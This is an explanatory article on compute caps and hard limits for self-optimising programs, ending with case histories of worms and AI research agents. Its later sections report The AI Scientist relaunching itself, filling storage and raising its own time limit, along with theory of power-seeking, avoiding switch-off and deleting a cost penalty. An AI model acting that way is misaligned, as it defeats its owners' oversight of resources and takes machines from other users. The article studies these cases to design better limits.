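# Resource limits and compute caps for self-optimising algorithms that use all available capacity

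## What resource limits are and which algorithms need them

A resource limit caps how much computing time, memory, storage or money a program may use. Administrators of shared computers have long set such limits, mostly to stop one user from crowding out the rest. A disk quota, for example, might prevent a user from storing more than 50 gigabytes. Most programs never come near their limits because they do a fixed job and exit. But a program that searches for improvements to its own code has no natural stopping point, and extra hardware lets it search more.

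A program that rewrites and tests its own scheduling code might run on a shared cluster of 64 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning). It may start worker processes to test several versions at once, and each call to the outside language model that proposes the rewrites costs money. Its owner expects the job to need about 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU busy for one hour). With the whole cluster free, the program would pass that estimate in under 16 hours. If nobody stopped it, it could use 64 × 24 × 30 = 46,080 GPU-hours in a 30-day month without malfunctioning, which is 46 times the estimate, and the model calls would add to the bill.

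Such a program is a *self-optimising algorithm* because it changes its own code, settings or search method to score better on a given measure, which here might be the number of jobs the cluster finishes in a day. It is also *capacity-filling*, meaning its designer built it to use any idle computing capacity it can reach. Either property can occur alone; for example, a program that retunes its own cache size once a night is self-optimising but not capacity-filling.

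A *resource limiter* refuses, slows or stops work once use reaches a set amount. That amount may be a *compute cap*, a fixed maximum of computation for one run, system or owner, or a *budget*, an amount granted for a task and used up as the work proceeds. The limiter depends on a *meter*, which measures how much of a resource the program has used, and an *enforcement point*, where requests for resources are allowed or refused. On a cluster, the enforcement point is usually the job scheduler. The program is meant to stay inside a restricted environment called the *sandbox*, and the meter may not count work that starts outside it.

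*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a proposal for budgeting AI agents, requires that $c_i(t) \leq b_i$ for every resource $i$, where $c_i(t)$ is the measured use of that resource at time $t$ and $b_i$ is its budget. The run ends when any one budget is exhausted, however much remains of the others.

A *hard limit* is one the program cannot exceed. A *soft limit* is a warning, instruction or penalty that doesn't stop the program from using more, such as an email to the owner at 800 GPU-hours or a line in the language model's instructions asking for brevity. Such instructions are weak. Ye and Tan cite work on a method called TALE, which found that language models often exceed a stated budget of tokens (the word fragments in which model use is billed) when the budget is tight.

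A program can exceed even a hard limit between meter readings, and the excess is called the *overshoot*. If the meter takes a reading every five minutes while all 64 GPUs are busy, the program can use up to 5.3 GPU-hours over the limit before the next reading. A *reservation* guards against this. Before a job starts, the limiter sets aside the most the job could use, such as 24 GPU-hours for eight GPUs running for three hours, and later returns whatever is unused.

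### Four bounds that all go by the name of limit

A cap on total use limits how much the whole task can consume, but not how fast. With a cap of 1,000 GPU-hours, the scheduling program cannot use 46,080. It can still take all 64 GPUs from Monday morning until late that night and keep every other user waiting.

A rate limit caps how fast a program can call a model, for instance at 60 calls a minute, which protects the provider from bursts. A slow loop can stay well within that limit and still become expensive. At two calls a minute, a thirtieth of the allowed rate, it makes 86,400 calls in 30 days, which cost $4,320 at five cents each.

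A timeout ends a single job after a set time. With a two-hour timeout, the program can still fill the cluster for a month by submitting 23,040 single-GPU jobs that each finish just inside the limit. Timeouts also tend to stop the wrong jobs. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that used about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks, in roughly 150 jobs on a shared cluster. The median substantive run took about two and a half hours, while the longest were multi-day validation runs. A three-hour timeout would have let at least half of the substantive runs finish but killed the multi-day validation runs.

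A timeout on the whole run is better, provided the hardware is fixed. Each experiment in *RSI-Master* (2026), where agents train language models unattended, had a 12-hour limit. This capped the smaller experiments, which ran on one GPU, at 12 GPU-hours, and the larger ones, which ran on eight, at 96. The same limit would allow up to 768 GPU-hours for a program that can start workers across 64 GPUs.

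A limit on simultaneous use, say eight GPUs at once, keeps the cluster open to others, but eight GPUs running for a month still use 5,760 GPU-hours, nearly six times what the owner expected to pay for. The obvious choice for the scheduling program is to limit both total GPU-hours and simultaneous use, with a separate dollar cap on model calls.

Most of the limits that developers get by default in off-the-shelf tools apply to one run or one moment. Ye and Tan compared eight popular frameworks for building agents and found iteration limits and timeouts in all of them, token limits in nearly all, full rate limiting in four, and cost budgets in none. They were arguing for their own framework, and one of their criteria is whether each rival has it, so their conclusion that the others lack "governance" is somewhat less convincing. Their list of controls is still useful.

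### Anytime and contract algorithms

How much is lost by stopping a program depends on what it has finished by then. An *anytime algorithm* can be interrupted at any point and return its best result so far, and longer runs give better results. A *contract algorithm* is given its running time before it starts and plans its work to fit; if stopped early, it may return nothing usable. (The term "anytime" sometimes covers both, in which case the first kind is called "interruptible".) *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) attributes interest in both to problems where the optimal answer is infeasible to compute or not worth the computation.

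A simple way to turn a contract algorithm into an anytime one is to run it repeatedly with doubling time allowances, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and keep the last complete result. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends. At almost 15 hours, the 8-hour run is unfinished and the last complete result comes from the 4-hour run. A program told the deadline in advance could have produced that result in 4 hours. As the runs lengthen, this worst-case loss approaches a factor of four. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, cite a proof that no other sequence of runs on one processor has a smaller worst-case loss.

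For $m$ processors working in parallel they prove that the best possible factor is

$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

which is 4 for one processor and about 1.08 for 64. In elapsed time, then, a 64-GPU cluster makes the distinction between the two kinds of algorithm almost vanish. In GPU-hours the opposite happens. All 64 GPUs stay busy until the interruption, and the result that counts came from a run on one of them, so the worst-case cost is about 69 times that of a single run with the right allowance. An owner who counts hours on the clock and an owner who counts GPU-hours would choose different designs.

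Knowing the budget in advance also helps. If the budget is certain, a contract algorithm can run once at full length and lose nothing. If the stopping time is only a forecast, *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that a schedule built around it can cut the loss from a factor of four to two when the forecast is right, and still guarantee four when it is wrong. But the paper also shows that an arbitrarily small error in the forecast can bring the loss of such a schedule back to almost four. This is a reason to tell the program its exact budget and then keep to it.

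The scheduling program can be interrupted at some points but not others. Its outer search keeps the best scheduler found so far and can stop at any point between tests, but a single test, which might replay a day of cluster jobs, yields no score until it finishes. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving code with language models, has the same structure. On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve gave each candidate search program a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, while the outer loop carried the best construction forward (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

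### Why designers want capacity filled

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary code search. It keeps a pool of programs, has language models propose changes, scores the results and builds the next round from the good ones. Its designers optimised the whole pipeline for throughput, to test as many ideas as possible within a given computing budget, and they consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating one candidate. If those were GPU-hours, ten candidates would use up the scheduling program's entire estimate. Runs can also be small. In the 121 runs that *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) covers, a typical search of 100 iterations produced about 100 programs using 134 model calls and about 2.2 million tokens. In *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025), an attempt to evolve a scheduler for virtual machines took 200 to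 300 rounds of about two minutes each, or seven to ten hours in total. The total compute depends on the number of rounds and the compute used per test, both of which are set by the person running the search.

Hyperparameter search, which tries many training settings such as the learning rate, easily fills the available hardware because the trials are independent, so 64 GPUs can run 64 of them at once. A basic search ends when it has worked through its list of settings, but *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes one in which an agent kept adding jobs. On a workstation with four GPUs, the agent read the logs, decided which runs to continue, stop or replace, and queued new jobs when old ones hung or learned poorly.

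Agents that run whole machine-learning experiments go further in using available capacity. In *AlphaLab*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent with a dispatcher program that assigns each freed GPU to the next task in the queue, so that the cluster "never sits idle between experiments". In *Athanor* (2026), the command that requests a job returns immediately, so the agent can keep planning while the job waits for a GPU. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) advertises experiments around the clock, and in *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) show a session that has lasted more than eight hours, with six training runs in parallel. A cluster scheduler that lends idle machines to low-priority work similarly keeps capacity in use, but across all users' jobs.

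The first reason is money, since an idle GPU still costs its purchase price or its rent. Small gains matter at Google's scale. Novikov and colleagues report that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of the company's fleet-wide computing resources, which would otherwise go unused on machines that had run out of memory or processor time but not both. The figure is Google's own, though it comes from measurements after deployment as well as simulation. Google DeepMind (2025) says the gain allows more tasks to be completed on the same computational footprint, and Google Cloud now promotes AlphaEvolve to other businesses.

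The second reason is that more search often gives better results. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) evolved control programs, and increasing the number of model calls from 45 to 200 raised the success rate from 40% to 70%. *Position* (2026) compared two methods for repeated self-improvement by an AI system; one kept improving with every increase in computation, while the other soon levelled off. The benefit of more computation therefore depends on the method, and a system that uses all available capacity can use just as much when there is no benefit. One of the models that Hogan and colleagues tried in AlphaLab miscalculated its main metric throughout 33 experiments, which cost about 40 dollars in model calls. It diagnosed the error only after exhausting its budget.

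### Which systems need a hard limit

A soft limit is enough for many programs. For example, an owner who runs a sweep over 20 listed settings on their own workstation knows the maximum resource use before it starts, and the sweep uses only the owner's resources. Four properties make a soft limit insufficient, and an owner can check for each before the first run.

If a system can start more work, a limit on one process or job does not bound its total use, because each new job begins with a fresh allowance. AlphaLab's agents have a command shell, can submit cluster jobs and can launch further agents with the same tools. Hogan and colleagues capped each campaign at 50 experiments. Every campaign they report ended because it reached that cap, not because of the built-in rule to stop after 20 experiments without progress.

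A limit written in code that the program can edit is a soft limit, whatever its author intended. Systems differ in how much of their own code they can change. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) cites SICA as a system in which a single agent edits its own code. The paper's own system keeps the agent fixed and changes only the guidance and skills around it. AlphaEvolve's users mark the blocks of code it can change, and the rest stays as written. This protects a limit in the unmarked code from being rewritten, but the evolved block still runs, and any processes it starts must be counted too.

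An algorithm's need for a limit partly depends on whether it can spend money. Hardware has a physical ceiling, 64 GPUs in the running example, but the only ceiling on a paid service may be the account's credit limit. AlphaLab's campaigns cost $150 to $200 each in model calls, plus GPU time. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists the high price of model calls among the main obstacles to using them to evolve programs.

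If an algorithm can reach shared machines, other people who never agreed to the experiment have to wait longer to use them. An algorithm confined to the four-GPU workstation above could waste at most 96 GPU-hours a day, all of them belonging to the workstation's owner.

A yes to any of the four questions is enough reason to set a hard limit on that resource and enforce it from outside the program. All four answers are yes for the scheduling program, so before it runs unattended, its owner needs to set hard limits on GPU-hours, GPUs in use at once and dollars spent.

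## Why a capacity-filling algorithm does not stop by itself

Left alone, a search ends when it has nothing more to try or when another attempt would use more compute than the likely gain justifies. The scheduling program always has more to try, because the language model can generate another rewrite at any time. Whether it stops therefore depends on how much expected gain it requires per GPU-hour.

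Let $V(c)$ be the value of the best result after $c$ GPU-hours, and let $p$ be the price of one GPU-hour in the same units. The program's net score is

$$V(c) - pc$$

Another GPU-hour raises the net score if it adds more than $p$ to the value and lowers it if it adds less, so the best stopping point is where $V'(c) = p$. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, apply this rule to programs that must decide how long to reason before acting, such as a diagnosis program whose delays harm the patient. They add that there is only one such point if the returns keep diminishing and the cost of each extra hour never falls.

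Suppose $V(c) = 10 \ln c$ points. A logarithm is a reasonable guess for a blind search because the expected best score among $n$ candidates grows roughly as $\ln n$ if the scores are independent and exponentially distributed. Each doubling of the computation then adds 6.9 points. Since $V'(c) = 10/c$, the program stops at $c = 10/p$. The table compares this stopping point with an outside cap of 2,000 GPU-hours, twice the owner's estimate.

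| Price per GPU-hour | Where the program stops by itself | Value there | With a cap of 2,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 GPU-hours | 69.1 | Stops by itself at 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 GPU-hours | 92.1 | The cap stops it at 2,000, with a value of 76.0 |
| 0 | Never | No maximum | The cap stops it at 2,000, with a value of 76.0 |

The cap holds in all three cases, and the owner does not need to know which price the program uses. With a price of zero and no cap, running all 64 GPUs for a month would bring the value to 107.4, which is 31 points more than at the cap but takes 23 times the computation.

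How much the price matters depends on the shape of the curve. In one of Horvitz and Breese's examples, the value approaches a ceiling of 1, following $1 - e^{-kt}$ with $k = 0.1$ per second. The ideal run lasts 9.16 seconds at a price of 0.04 per second and 2.23 seconds at 0.08, so doubling the price cuts the run by three quarters. Cutting the price from 0.04 to a tenth of that adds only 23 seconds, whereas on the logarithmic curve the same cut makes the run ten times as long. At a price of zero, this program never stops either, because each further second still adds some value, even after two minutes, when the result has more than 99.999% of its final value.

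If computation carries no penalty, a program may continue even when the next computation does not look promising. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that, under a correct probability model, such a computation cannot make the answer worse in expectation, because the program can always ignore the result and return the answer it already had. When computation does carry a penalty, the best policy stops exactly when no available computation is worth more than its penalty. If the penalty is zero, the policy stops only if no further computation could improve the answer.

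Tuisov's model covers only procedures whose intermediate steps affect nothing except the final answer and the recorded costs. A test that takes a GPU from another user also affects that user, and the net score includes this effect only if the owner has included it in the price.

Even a correct price limits only the average run. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, studied programs that pay a fixed price $p$ for each simulation before choosing among several options. For the best possible policy they prove that the expected number of simulations $N$ satisfies

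$$\mathbb{E}[N] \leq \frac{\text{value of perfect information}}{p}$$

where the value of perfect information is how much better the choice would be if the program knew every option's true value. If those values lie between 0 and 1, a price of 0.001 allows at most 1,000 simulations on average. The bound grows without limit as the price approaches zero.

A single run can go on much longer than the average. One example from Hay and colleagues compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. If each simulation subtracts little enough from the payoff, the best policy keeps sampling the uncertain option while its successes and failures differ by at most one. The two counts can stay that close for any number of samples, though the probability shrinks exponentially. A program can therefore follow the best policy and still lose more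 to simulation than the decision is worth. In some simpler problems, Hay and colleagues can bound every run. In one of these problems, no run needs more than 247 simulations when each subtracts 0.001 from the payoff. They also note that a designer can add a budget from outside, which bounds every run in every problem.

### A cost penalty inside the objective

Instead of imposing an outside cap, the owner can subtract a penalty for computing from the program's score and let the program stop itself. With the right penalty, this works better than a cap alone. At 0.01 points per GPU-hour, the scheduling program stops at 1,000 GPU-hours. With no penalty and a cap of 2,000, it would use another 1,000 GPU-hours, worth 10 points to the owner, to gain 6.9 points.

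The price per GPU-hour is easy to set wrong. On the logarithmic curve, a price that is ten times too low makes the run ten times too long. A correct price can also become wrong without anyone changing it. If the owner switches the measure from jobs per day to jobs per week, every gain is seven times as large in the new units, and the program runs for 7,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,000.

The program must also estimate what the next test is worth. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that working out the best sequence of computations can be harder than solving the original problem. A perfect calculation would therefore often use more computation than it saved, so practical programs approximate. A common approximation considers only the next computation, and Hay and colleagues show that it tends to stop too early. If no single replay of a day's jobs could overturn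 the current favourite, this method values every replay at zero, even though three replays together might change the choice.

A rule that ends the search after 20 tests without improvement, like the one built into AlphaLab, is a cruder estimate of the same thing. In a blind search, there is a 50% chance that none of the second 20 candidates beats the best of the first 20, so the rule would often end the search by the 40th candidate.

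A penalty does not discourage the use of resources it leaves out. Suppose the score deducts 0.01 points per GPU-hour but ignores model calls. If a point is worth 200 dollars to the owner, the penalty is equivalent to 2 dollars per GPU-hour. The program can then raise its score by making 100 extra model calls to save one GPU-hour. At five cents a call, the owner pays 5 dollars to save 2. The bottom row of the table therefore applies to the program's use of model calls.

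The penalty is also in code that a self-optimising algorithm may be able to change. At 1,000 GPU-hours, the scheduling program has 69.1 points of value and a penalty of 10, for a net score of 59.1. Deleting the penalty raises the score to 69.1 without improving the schedule. That is a larger gain than doubling the computation would bring, and a search that compares scores will keep the change even if it has no model of the penalty's purpose.

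The owner could prevent this by calculating the score outside the program's reach. But the same outside code could then enforce a cap directly, and the owner would not need to find the right penalty for using compute.

Many writers on advanced AI expect such systems to preserve their goals. If they are right, a more sophisticated program might protect its own penalty, because by its present standards a future version without one would waste GPU-hours. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues instead that rationally pursuing a goal does not require keeping it. An owner has little reason to risk the cluster on either view.

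According to *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), a penalty for running past a set time would have to exceed the highest reward the model could ever receive. The logarithmic curve has no highest reward. Suppose the owner deducts 20 points if the scheduling program passes 2,000 GPU-hours. The program still gains by passing that limit if it goes beyond about 14,800 GPU-hours, which all 64 GPUs can supply in under ten days. A penalty of 32 points would deter it over a month, but over two months the penalty would need to be 39 points. To set a large enough penalty, the owner would have to know the most computing the program could ever use, which a cap is supposed to make unnecessary.

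A cost penalty is still useful as a soft limit below the cap. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through its graphical interface, treats the amount of effort given to reasoning, tools, gathering evidence and checking results as a trade-off between benefits and costs. Each of these activities adds delay. The scheduling program could similarly give most candidates a short replay and save the full-day replay for the promising ones.

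The program should subtract a compute penalty from each test's value, not simply rank tests by value per GPU-hour. A test that uses one GPU-hour and is expected to gain 0.1 points has twice the ratio of one that uses 100 GPU-hours and is expected to gain 5. But with a penalty of 0.01 points per GPU-hour, the small test gains 0.09 points net and the large one gains 4. Tuisov warns that ranking by ratio can be a useful shortcut but is not the best policy in general.

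### Predicting use from the code

For some programs, but not all, the owner can tell from the code how much computing the program will use, and the cluster can reject it if that is too much. The sweep over 20 listed settings is one such program, since its owner can add up the maximum in advance.

The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve it for every program. If a perfect predictor existed, someone could write a program that applies the predictor to its own code, then loops forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about that program.

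Whether a program will use more than 2,000 GPU-hours is an easier question than whether it will ever stop, because a cluster's owner can always find out by running it for that long. But Turing's argument also rules out a reliable shortcut. If a predictor always gave an answer within 10 GPU-hours, a program could run the predictor on itself, stop at once if the answer was "over 2,000", and otherwise continue past 2,000, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

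Few people would write such a program on purpose, but even very small programs that use no trick can be hard to predict. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) studied Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A machine with five states and two symbols has ten rules. Of all such machines that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps.

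Two researchers found the record-holding machine in 1989. Proving that no other machine beats it took until 2024, because someone had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. No general method worked for thirteen of them, so each needed an individual proof. One of the thirteen settles into a repeating loop only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps.

With a sixth state, the longest run has more steps than an exponential tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. One 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Predicting whether that machine stops would require settling the conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

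These results assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so an observer could in principle follow it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the published version of the earlier paper, that this check would take a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it. One megabit of memory has about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states. The scheduling program is even harder to predict because it changes its own code in response to replies from an outside model that the owner cannot inspect.

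A step counter removes the need to predict whether a program will stop. It counts the program's steps and stops the program when the total reaches the limit. This works for any program, provided that the counter runs outside it and covers all of its processes. However, the counter cannot distinguish a program in an endless loop from one that needs another ten minutes.

A limiter that counts GPU-hours is also unaffected by a well-known impossibility result about controlling AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) defines containment as a control that blocks a program when there is reason to predict harm to humans and otherwise lets it run. The proof adds a harmful instruction to the end of an arbitrary harmless program. Always predicting the harm would require knowing whether the original program ever finishes, which Turing showed cannot be done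 for every program. The result rules out only containment defined this way, so the title is too broad. The limiter does not need to predict harm, because it stops every program at 2,000 GPU-hours. It does not prevent harm that a program can do before reaching that limit.

Ethereum counts a program's instructions instead of predicting whether the program will stop. It is a shared ledger whose participants run programs, called contracts, on their own machines. *Computation And Turing-Completeness*, a chapter of its white paper, describes the danger that a malicious user could tie up every machine with an endless loop. Bitcoin avoids this problem with a programming language that has no loops. Ethereum allows loops, but it charges every contract for its instructions in a unit called *gas*, and a contract that runs out of gas stops.

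*Termination of Ethereum's Smart Contracts* (Genet, Jensen and Sauvage) proves that every contract must eventually stop. The proof mainly assumes that every instruction uses some gas, except the few that end execution, and that contracts can call one another only to a limited depth. The depth limit matters because, in Ethereum's formal specification, a contract that calls another does not immediately lose the gas it passes on. A contract could therefore call itself repeatedly, without using up gas, until it reached the maximum depth. The actual implementations deduct the gas when the call is made, which makes the proof much easier. The scheduling program has the same problem when it starts worker processes, and deducting each worker's allowance from the program's own budget at that point solves it.

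The proof holds for any prices above zero, but badly chosen prices weaken the protection. In 2016, bad prices for some instructions led to several denials of service, and Ethereum's developers had to raise the price of eight instructions in October and one more in November. A step count protects a system only to the extent that it tracks the scarce resource, which for the cluster is GPU-hours.

A single call to a language model always ends, because the software counts tokens and cuts the reply off at a fixed limit. Melo and colleagues point out that this guarantee of stopping disappears when the model runs in a loop, as agents do, and that a step counter over the whole run restores it. One of their designs puts this counter among the model's own parameters, which would be a poor choice for an algorithm that can rewrite itself, because it could change the counter.

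### Whether goal-directed systems seek resources

So far the program has used only capacity it could already access. A stronger claim is that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would try to gain access to more.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that advanced AI systems will tend to develop certain drives unless their designers take care to prevent it. One is to improve themselves, because a lasting improvement helps a system reach its goals over its entire future. Another is to acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. The harmless goal of playing good chess therefore gives the robot a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

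Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with nearly all of the final ones. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more supercomputers. He did not take such scenarios very seriously, because he expected people to test a system thoroughly before deploying it.

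*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of the claim. As a small example, suppose an agent can go either straight to final state A, in which it is switched off, or to a junction from which it can choose among final states B, C and D. If the four final states have four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them. The highest reward falls on A in 6 of these and on B, C or D in the other 18, so for three quarters of the assignments the best policy is to avoid being switched off and go to the junction. The agent needs no desire to survive, because the junction leads to more of the states where the highest reward might be.

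The theorem extends this counting argument to *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. It assumes that the model has finitely many states, that the agent follows an optimal policy, and that the environment has a symmetry that matches the options on the smaller side with some of those on the larger side. Its conclusion holds for most reward functions, but not all. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as established in the settings where people have been able to prove or measure it, but stresses that such results describe tendencies across possible goals, not facts about any particular agent.

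Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the requirement of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) reaches similar conclusions for many procedures that someone can redirect to a different goal, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes the original theorem, makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

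In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory and found much less convergence than Bostrom had claimed. Gallow found that if an agent's desires are chosen at random, rational choice leans towards options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more choices open later. But for most items on Bostrom's list, including survival and acquiring resources, Gallow saw no reason to think the agent is more likely than not to pursue them.

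One reply is that none of Gallow's models includes an action like gathering resources now to use later, so one cannot conclude from them that such actions are unlikely. This reply is somewhat persuasive, and Gallow's own finding about keeping choices open is close to Turner and colleagues' theorem. For computing power, the disagreement depends on what a program must give up or risk to get more of it. A program that can leave spare GPUs idle loses nothing by having them, for the same reason that an extra computation cannot make its expected answer worse if it uses no time or other resources. If getting the GPUs takes time or makes someone likely to switch the program off, whether the program would seek them depends on its actual goal and situation, and counting possible goals does not settle the question.

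Gallow and Turner et al. both reason about many possible goals at once, but designers choose goals for a purpose. The scheduling program's owner picked its one score, so what is true for most scores may not be true for that one.

A second objection is that a system may not do what would help it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates the claim that certain means would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed from the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. Bostrom's definition combines the two. More GPUs would help the scheduling program whatever it was trying to improve, but if its code can only submit jobs to one cluster, it will not try to obtain GPUs elsewhere unless a rewrite gives it a way to do so.

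*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* also questions the first of these claims. Bostrom's argument depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and the paper argues that neither probability-based nor fit-based accounts of promotion give the argument the support it needs.

These objections don't affect the stopping rule, which needs only a program that searches, a score that more searching can improve, and a compute price of zero. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state Turing machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true, the machine will run forever on any computer that hosts it, but it will never try to obtain another. Minsky's machine, working on the same problem, would try to take over every computer on Earth. Both need a cap, but only Minsky's would have a reason to get around it. Owners who accept Omohundro's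 and Bostrom's argument should therefore worry more about how secure the limiter is, but even those who reject it must keep the limiter out of the scheduling program's reach, because a blind search can delete a limit as easily as a penalty.

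## What has happened when limits were missing or within the program's reach

### Worms that spread to idle machines

Some of the earliest capacity-filling programs ran at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which had more than 100 Alto computers on one network. At night, many of these computers only tested their own memory. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes using them to run "worms", programs split into segments that each run on a different computer. If one segment fails, the others find an idle machine and copy the program to it.

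Each segment carried the number of machines the worm was supposed to occupy, so the limit on the worm's size was part of the worm. Shoch and Hupp also wanted to assure users that a worm would never write to a disk left in an idle machine, so they omitted the disk driver from the program.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted one, its memory test ran briefly before the worm took the machine over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted, so that every new copy crashed as it started. The worm counted only live copies, so it was always short of its target and kept looking for more machines.

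The worm had a limit on how many segments could run at once but none on how many it could start. The scheduling program would have the same fault if it were allowed eight workers at a time and replaced each one that died. If every worker crashed after a minute, the program would start 11,520 workers a day without ever running more than eight at once.

Some of the machines were in locked rooms, where nobody could switch them off. Shoch and Hupp had prepared an emergency stop, a separate control program that sent a message over the network to make every worm stop, whatever else it was doing. This left 100 dead machines around the building. The rule about disks held because a program without a disk driver cannot write to a disk, even when it malfunctions.

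The count could also go wrong without a corrupted copy. If a network fault separated the two segments of a two-segment worm, each would treat the other as dead and replace it with a new segment. Once the network was working again, there would be two worms, each the right size by its own count.

Shoch and Hupp later added a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew too large. After the initial test period, the worms ran without problems until someone stopped them on purpose, in one case after more than a month. The watcher may not be the only reason, since the segments had also begun to exchange more information and to shut themselves down if they kept missing each other's reports.

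Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the Internet in November 1988. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security with a program that would spread widely but use little computing time.

The limit on copying was again in the worm's own code. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, and if the answer was yes, it normally did not add another. Morris feared that administrators would fake this answer to keep the worm out, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time the answer was yes.

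This exception in practice removed the limit of one copy per computer. A computer that received 70 infection attempts would end up with about ten extra copies, each of which tried to infect other computers. Morris had greatly underestimated how many attempts there would be. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding.

Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but it arrived too late because the network was so clogged. Administrators had to disconnect and clean their machines themselves. The court estimated that this cost from $200 to more than $53,000 at each site. The worm at PARC had left the network usable, so the stop message got through.

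### Programs that write code

Both worms were fixed programs with mistakes in them. A program that writes code can make new mistakes as it runs and can also change its own limit.

The AI Scientist, developed by Sakana AI with researchers at two universities, automates machine-learning research. It uses language models to propose ideas, edit and run the code for experiments, and write papers. Its developers generated hundreds of papers in a week at about $15 each, largely on one machine with eight GPUs. They gave the experiments a time limit, but *The AI Scientist* (2024) says the system had "minimal direct sandboxing".

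In one run, the system wrote an experiment that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until someone intervened. In another, it saved a copy of the model after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes tried to raise the limit instead of making the code faster.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, adds that the time limit was two hours and that the edit raised it to four. On a machine with eight GPUs, the extra two hours would allow at most 16 more GPU-hours per execution. The collection quotes the system's developers as saying the code ran in a "controlled sandbox", but this is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper. The paper is probably the better guide, since its authors wrote it sooner after the events and listed the weak sandboxing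 as a shortcoming. They recommended running the system in a container with restricted internet access and limited storage.

*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the incidents as a textbook example of instrumental convergence, because the system gave itself more time, used more storage and started more copies of itself in order to write a paper. One commenter, apparently the user nostalgebraist, disagrees in a long reply, pointing out that there was no sandbox to escape and, as far as anyone knows, no rule against changing the time limit. The limit seems to have been in the experiment script, which the developers had asked the system to edit.

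The reply attributes the restarts to confusing instructions, which the language model could have read as a request to add the command that runs the experiment. It describes the storage incident as a simple mistake, since the extra copies of the model did not help the experiment.

This account is partly a reconstruction. The published screenshots do not match the released logs, and the time-limit edit seems to involve an earlier version of the code, which could have contained a warning. But other details support the reply. The system normally returned time-outs to its coding assistant as problems to fix, up to four times, and raising the limit is an easy way to fix a time-out. The developers had also forgotten to create a results folder for one set of experiments, and the system found and fixed the error in every successful run. They were pleased with that fix, although it came from the same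 tendency to change whatever prevented the code from finishing.

Another commenter compared the system to a junior engineer who raises a timeout so that a failing test will pass, and added that the outcome is unwelcome whatever the reason. For the owner of the scheduling program, the innocent explanation is more worrying than a desire for more computing power. Such a desire might arise only in unusual systems, but any program that rewrites code could make the same edit if its time limit were in a file it could change. In the released version of The AI Scientist, the time limit is in the program that runs the experiments, which, according to the reply, the system cannot modify.

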